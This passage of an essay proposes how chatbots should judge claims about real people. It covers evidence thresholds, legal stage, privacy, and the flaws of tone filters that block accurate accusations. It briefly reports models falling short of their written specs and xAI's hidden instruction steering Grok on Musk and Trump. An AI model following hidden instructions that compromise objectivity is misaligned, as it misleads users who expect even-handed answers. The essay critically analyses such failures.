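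| Anthropic: no deceptive or misleading information about a person | User | Truth and purpose |
| Anthropic: no shaming, humiliating or harassing | User | Purpose, and partly tone |
| Anthropic: no misuse of private information | User | Privacy |
| Google: no errors that could seriously harm health, safety or finances | Model | Truth and harm |
| Google: no malicious attacks or bullying | Model | Purpose and tone |

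None of these rules requires a model to hide a well-supported accusation because it sounds bad. When chatbots do that, the cause is more likely training, a classifier or a separate filter. The rules for users can't prevent hallucinations, because someone who innocently asks whether Hallworth has a criminal record hasn't broken any policy, even if the chatbot invents a conviction.

Models don't always follow the written rules set for them. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 such rules and reports compliance gaps of up to 20%. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that production models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, which usually aims up to three months ahead of current behaviour. It also explains that the Model Spec covers the model, not the whole product. The Model Spec therefore doesn't cover a filter that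 stops ChatGPT at the name "Brian Hood", even though the effect on a user is much the same as a model refusing to discuss him.

In the same post, OpenAI promises never to use hidden system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity, which would rule out an instruction like the one xAI gave Grok about Musk and Trump. Outsiders can't easily verify that OpenAI keeps this promise, but because it is public, employees and journalists can at least hold the company to it.

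### A proposed policy in five questions

The policy below is a proposal. It combines parts of the developers' rules with lessons from courts, regulators and editors, and no developer has adopted it in this form. For each statement about a real person, the system would ask:

1. Is this a factual claim, or is it opinion, fiction or satire?
2. Is the evidence about the right person?
3. Does a source support this exact claim, including its legal stage and date?
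4. Is the support strong enough for the harm the claim would do if it were false?
5. Is there a separate reason, such as privacy, to withhold it?

None of the questions is about tone. A system would usually take them in order, but it can skip ahead when a later answer is obvious. If somebody asks for a private person's home address, the system doesn't need to verify the address before withholding it.

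#### Fact, opinion, fiction or satire

If a statement is an opinion, the system should check the facts it rests on. For fiction and satire, it should check whether readers would take the claims as fact. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks for made-up government statistics for a satirical article, and allows the request because the user doesn't expect them to be true.

A user who invents a theft and asks for a realistic news report accusing a real neighbour of it knows that the story is made up, but people who later read the report may not. The model could write an absurd sketch about a president, which nobody would mistake for news, but decline to write a believable police report about a shopkeeper. A label such as "satire" helps, but people can remove it when they copy the text.

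#### The right person

Besides a matching name, the chatbot should look for at least one detail that links the source to the person, such as a profession, an age or a town, and more than one if the claim is serious or the name is common. If several people fit, it can ask the user which one they mean. It should not combine their records or assume that a criminal with the same name is the person in question just because no other candidate turned up.

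#### The exact claim, its stage and its date

Police may suspect someone, prosecutors may charge them, and a court may convict or acquit them. An appeal court may then reverse the result. Each of these is a different claim and needs its own evidence.

An accurate description of a person can quickly become outdated, as happened with the film producer Harvey Weinstein. In October 2017 journalists published allegations of sexual abuse against him. New York prosecutors charged him in May 2018, and a jury convicted him in February 2020. The state's highest court overturned that conviction in April 2024. The ruling did not affect his separate conviction in California. In June 2025 a second New York jury convicted him on one charge. "A New York jury convicted him in 2020" is still true, but a reader who learns only this would not know about the two later decisions.

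A system should therefore search for the latest stage, even when the model remembers an earlier one with confidence.

#### Strong enough support

How much support is enough depends on what could go wrong. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true given the evidence, *B* the benefit of telling users if it is true, and *H* the harm of telling them if it is false. *H* includes both the claim's seriousness and the harm to people who rely on it. Stating the claim does more good than harm on average if

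*pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*

which is the same as

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that naming the wrong employer does four times as much harm as naming the right one does good. The chatbot should then name an employer only if it is at least 80% sure. If a false accusation of fraud does 19 times as much harm as a true one does good, the chatbot should be at least 95% sure before making one. If harm to readers counts, the chatbot also needs strong evidence to say that someone has a medical licence, even though the claim is flattering and, if false, might never hurt that person.

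The formula has the awkward consequence that a chatbot could state less certain accusations as fact when they concern public figures. Voters benefit more from learning about a minister's fraud than about a stranger's. If *B* is four times larger for the minister and *H* stays the same, the threshold falls from 95% to 83%. American libel law tolerates more errors about public figures for a related reason. A developer can instead keep the 95% threshold for stating an accusation as fact, and let public importance affect whether the chatbot reports that someone else has made the accusation.

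No model can calculate *p* precisely, so a working policy would instead specify the type of evidence each claim needs. A single dated page might be enough to name someone's employer. A claim about an award needs confirmation from the organisation that gave it or from a reliable report. A claim about a crime needs a court record that clearly identifies the person, or original reporting by a newsroom that corrects its mistakes. For serious claims about private people, the model's memory alone should never be enough.

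#### Reasons to withhold a true claim

Privacy is the most common reason to withhold a claim that has passed every other test, and editors already make such decisions about addresses, illnesses, victims and old minor offences. A court order or a local law can also be a reason. The system should record which reason it used, because otherwise a developer could block anything embarrassing about a politician and claim it was for privacy.

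### Six possible responses

After these questions, the chatbot has six ways to respond, ordered from most to least informative. It should choose the most informative one that the evidence and any privacy reason allow.

The model can state the claim, as in "A court convicted Hallworth of forgery in 2019." It can also attribute a claim that it can't confirm, as in "The local newspaper reported in May that two clients had accused her of taking bribes." Attribution is suitable only if the newspaper is credible and the accusation matters to the question. OpenAI recommends something similar for a company takeover, where the model should mention reports of a possible motive and add that neither company has confirmed it.

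Qualifying means adding a limit that the reader needs, such as "The register shows a conviction in 2019, but I couldn't find out whether she appealed." The chatbot should correct the user when evidence contradicts them. If someone asks about Hallworth's sentence for bribery, the chatbot can reply that the court register lists a conviction for forgery and none for bribery. A complete register would list any bribery conviction, so the missing entry is evidence that there wasn't one. A lack of reports about an affair isn't comparable evidence, because an affair can happen without being reported.

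If there is no useful evidence either way, the chatbot should say it doesn't know. "I found no reliable information about this" is better than "There is no evidence", which suggests a more thorough search than the chatbot has made. The chatbot should also avoid repeating the accusation in detail, since some readers will remember only that part.

Declining is for claims that the chatbot should withhold whether or not they are true. The chatbot needs to decline consistently, because if it answers "I don't know" when it has found nothing about an affair and "I can't discuss that" when it has found something, its refusal confirms the affair. OpenAI applies this reasoning to confidential instructions, where a model should give the same refusal whether or not the secret exists.

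The Model Spec also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking is sensible, but it depends on whether the answer is right, which is uncertain when the model responds. The threshold formula helps with the choice of response because it accounts for how likely the answer is to be wrong and how much harm a wrong answer would do.

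### What a developer should do after a complaint

A developer that learns of a possible error should recheck the claim against evidence rather than defer to the complainant's wishes. During the check, the chatbot should stop making the claim if it is serious and weakly supported, but can keep making it if it has strong support, such as a conviction in the court register. The developer should not ask someone to prove that they never committed a crime that its chatbot made up.

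Anthropic gives an email address and a feedback button for reporting inaccurate answers, but its policy sets no deadline for a reply. OpenAI wants its models to acknowledge significant errors immediately and change course, which helps the user in that conversation but not the next person who asks. A better process would give the complainant a decision and a reason within a fixed time, and let them appeal.

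The developer also has to test whether the correction worked, because a chatbot can produce the same accusation in response to a different question. Suppose the developer asks 300 varied questions about the person and the false claim never appears. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no errors would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the developer can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1% for questions like these. But if people ask a million questions a year about a celebrity, a rate below 1% could still mean thousands of false answers, so a serious claim about a famous person needs many more tests.

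### Six examples

All six people below are invented.

| Claim | What decides it | Response | Likely result of a tone filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A court convicted a minister of corruption, and she has appealed | Strong support and a clear legal stage | State the conviction and the appeal | Blocks it |
| A teacher committed an assault, of which a jury acquitted him | The exact claim has no support | Correct it by reporting the acquittal | Blocks both the accusation and the acquittal |
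| A private person is having an affair | Privacy | Decline without searching | Blocks it |
| A scientist won a prize that she never won | The prize's official list contradicts it | Correct it | Lets it through |
| A nurse works at a hospital that she left last year | The evidence is old | Qualify it with a date, or correct it | Lets it through |
| A landlord kept a user's deposit unfairly | The user is the only source | Help, and attribute the complaint to the user | Blocks it |

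The tone filter gives the right result only for the affair.

The minister's case is simple as long as the chatbot mentions the appeal. Some readers would consider "corrupt minister" a fair summary, but it leaves out that the legal process hasn't finished. If she wins, the developer needs the chatbot's answer to change soon afterwards, and searching each time someone asks would be more reliable than using the model's memory.

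The teacher's acquittal shows only that the prosecution failed to prove its case to the required standard, not that he did nothing, so the chatbot should report the verdict and stop there. If a civil court later ordered him to pay damages over the same incident, the chatbot should report both results, because civil courts require less proof. It should not bring up the trial when a parent merely asks which subject he teaches. He is a private person, and mentioning the trial could revive the suspicion even if the chatbot described the verdict correctly.

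Searching for information about the affair could itself do harm if the chatbot gathered gossip from several websites in one place. But if a politician gave a public contract to a lover, the chatbot might be justified in reporting both the contract and the relationship, provided both had strong support, because the relationship would help explain a possible abuse of office.

If a user asks for help introducing the scientist at a conference and doesn't ask about prizes, the chatbot should leave the prize out. If the user believes that she won it, the chatbot should check the official list and correct the mistake. If the list is incomplete, the chatbot could say only "I couldn't confirm this".

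The nurse's employer is usually a low-stakes detail, and "Her profile listed this hospital in 2025" is enough. But if the hospital is now under investigation for patient deaths, an error about when she worked there could link her to those deaths. The same claim would then be more serious, and the system should look for the dates of her employment.

The landlord's case is different because the user may have first-hand knowledge that no search could find. The chatbot can't verify the complaint, but it can still help the user write to the landlord or a housing authority. The letter should keep to what the user reports, such as "You have not returned my deposit of £900", rather than "You steal from your tenants", which claims much more. The chatbot should suggest the same restraint for a public review, and it should not repeat the complaint as fact to anyone else who asks about the landlord.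 A system that blocked every accusation without a published source couldn't help users complain about anyone the press had ignored.

### When the model has little evidence

A chatbot will find almost nothing about most private people. Critics could fairly object that the policy then amounts to a politely worded name block, and that someone who asks whether a new partner has a history of violence will get no help.

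The policy often leaves that person without an answer, but unlike a name block, it allows new evidence to change the response. If the user uploads a court judgment, the chatbot can explain what it says and check whether it concerns the right man. It can also explain how to search official records or contact a service that helps people check a partner's history. Inventing an answer would be worse for both people, since a false "He has no record" could put the user in danger and a false accusation could ruin the partner.

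### When the sources favour the powerful

Rich and influential people can threaten newspapers with lawsuits, settle claims in secret and pay for favourable coverage. A policy that depends on published evidence could therefore protect them better than it protects a building inspector.

Requiring a conviction before mentioning any accusation would have kept the allegations against Weinstein out of a chatbot's answers for more than two years after journalists published them. The proposal avoids this by accepting careful investigative reporting as grounds for an attributed claim. The answer should include a denial, but not treat it as a reason to disregard the evidence.

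The system also has to judge whether its sources are independent. Anthropic bans its customers from setting up networks of websites that pose as unaffiliated and repeat the same claims to influence AI systems. Someone using another company's tools can still do it, so the system shouldn't count ten such websites as ten sources. But even a careful system will reproduce some of the press's failures. If every newspaper in a country is afraid to investigate its president, the system may have to rely on foreign reporters and court documents, and sometimes neither will be available.

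### Whether attribution spreads the accusation

"A newspaper reported that he abused a child" can damage a man almost as much as "He abused a child". Under the repetition rule in English libel law, someone who repeats an accusation generally has to defend the accusation itself, even if they name who made it.

Attributing a claim to a source may lower the threshold only slightly. Suppose that attributing the fraud accusation halves the harm it does if it is false, from 19 times the benefit to 9.5 times. By the formula, the threshold falls from 95% to 9.5/10.5, or about 90%. Attribution would lower the threshold much further if it kept most readers from believing the claim, but there is little reason to expect that when the source is a respected newspaper.

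A chatbot should repeat an allegation, with attribution, only if a responsible source has investigated it and the public has a good reason to know, or if the fact that someone made the allegation matters in itself. A criminal charge against a serving minister matters in itself because it may affect whether she can do her job. An anonymous post about a shopkeeper meets neither condition, and adding "according to a post online" wouldn't change that.

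### The cost of checking

A developer with millions of users could never afford the time or money to check every claim as carefully as a newspaper's lawyer would.

Most claims about people need only a light check. When many people ask about the same celebrity, the AI system can reuse a recent check, as long as it records the date. It can also give a short answer first and add more when the checks finish. If checking a serious claim would cost too much, leaving it out is still cheaper for the developer than publishing it unchecked and correcting it later. However, the user loses the information if the claim was true.

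### Laws that punish true statements

In some countries, a true statement about a person can be an offence. Article 230 of Japan's Penal Code makes it a crime to damage someone's reputation by publicly alleging facts, whether or not they are true. The next provision exempts statements that the speaker can prove, if they concern the public interest and the speaker made them solely to benefit the public. For statements about public officials and candidates for office, proof of truth is enough.

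South Korea's Criminal Act had a similar offence when the Constitutional Court upheld it by five votes to four in February 2021. The maximum prison sentence was two years for a true statement and five years for a false one. A true statement made solely in the public interest was exempt. Critics argue that the offence discourages victims of abuse from naming their abusers, because victims may have to convince a court of their motives as well as the facts. Politicians have proposed repealing it, so a developer would need to check the current text.

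English law protects true statements more strongly, but it makes an exception for old convictions. Under the Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974, many convictions become "spent" after a period that depends on the sentence. Someone who publishes a spent conviction loses the defence of truth if the convicted person proves malice. Malice here means an irrelevant, spiteful or otherwise improper motive, which differs from "actual malice" in American law.

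Hallworth's forgery conviction may already be spent, depending on her sentence. A chatbot would have a good reason to mention it to a builder who asked about her work, but a user who wanted help sending it to her neighbours to humiliate her would have no good reason. Anthropic's rule against shaming people could also apply to that request.

Data protection law can limit the use of spent convictions even when they are used without malice. In 2018 the English High Court decided claims by two businessmen, NT1 and NT2, who wanted Google to remove search results about their spent convictions. It ruled against NT1, who was still in business and had shown no remorse, because the information could still help people who dealt with him. It ruled for NT2, who had shown remorse and whose past offence had little to do with his current work. Neither truth nor tone can explain the different rulings, since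 both convictions were real and both sounded bad.

These laws show that truth can't be the only condition, which is why the proposal has a fifth question. They don't support filtering by tone, because a Japanese newspaper can report a politician's proven corruption in full. Courts haven't settled how criminal laws that depend on a speaker's motives would apply to a chatbot.

A developer may have to follow a country's restrictive law there, but it shouldn't apply that law to users elsewhere. It should also tell the affected users that a local law limits the answer. Otherwise, a user in Seoul might wrongly conclude that there are no allegations against a businessman. OpenAI has committed to being open about significant changes it makes to its models' behaviour because of local laws.

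### Whether seriousness brings tone back in

Most claims that could badly damage a person also sound unfavourable. A policy that requires stronger evidence for such claims will therefore withhold more accurate bad news than accurate good news, even if it doesn't measure tone.

The bias can be large. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 claims, 180 of the true ones were negative and 720 were neutral or flattering. If the stricter standard wrongly withheld 30% of the true negative claims and the normal standard withheld 5% of the other true claims, users would lose 54 accurate negative claims and 36 accurate neutral or flattering ones. An accurate negative claim would be six times as likely to be withheld. That is much better than the tone filter, which blocks all 180, but a politician with a bad record would still benefit.

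However, only the proposed policy would release an accusation once a journalist found the court judgment supporting it. It also covers serious claims that a tone filter ignores, such as a false birth notice or an invented celebrity endorsement. So the objection identifies a real drawback of requiring strong evidence, but it doesn't show that the two policies are the same. A developer can reduce this drawback by searching harder for evidence about serious claims, rather than setting a high standard and rejecting everything that fails a quick search.

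The developer should also measure the remaining bias, using the test proposed earlier for tone effects in chatbots' descriptions of politicians. If the system withholds a much larger share of unfavourable claims than of favourable claims with equally strong evidence, the developer has unintentionally built a partial tone filter.

### What tone is still good for

Tone can help a developer choose which claims to check first. Suppose the developer can check only 300 of the 1,000 claims. If it picks them at random, it will check about 30 of the 100 false claims. If it checks all 220 negative claims first and picks the other 80 at random, it will check about 46.

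| Method | False claims blocked | True claims blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Block every negative claim | 40 | 180 |
| Check 300 claims at random | 24 | 27 |
| Check negative claims first, then 80 others | 37 | 25 |

Checking negative claims before blocking them stops nearly as many false claims as the tone filter does, but only about a seventh as many true ones. Both methods use the same classifier, so the improvement comes from sending the claims it flags to a checker instead of blocking them all.

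This method still leaves about 54 of the 60 neutral or flattering falsehoods unchecked, so a developer should reserve some of its checks for the kinds of harmless-sounding claims that led to the libel cases. A classifier trained to estimate seriousness would probably be better at selecting claims to check than one trained on tone.

Tone is also useful for editing. A chatbot can report that Hallworth forged certificates without calling her a disgrace, and a classifier could flag the insult so that the model rewrites the sentence but still mentions her conviction. Tone may also help detect harassment, for instance when a user asks for the twentieth cruel message about the same former partner. The model should stop then because of what the user is doing to that person, even if every message is true.
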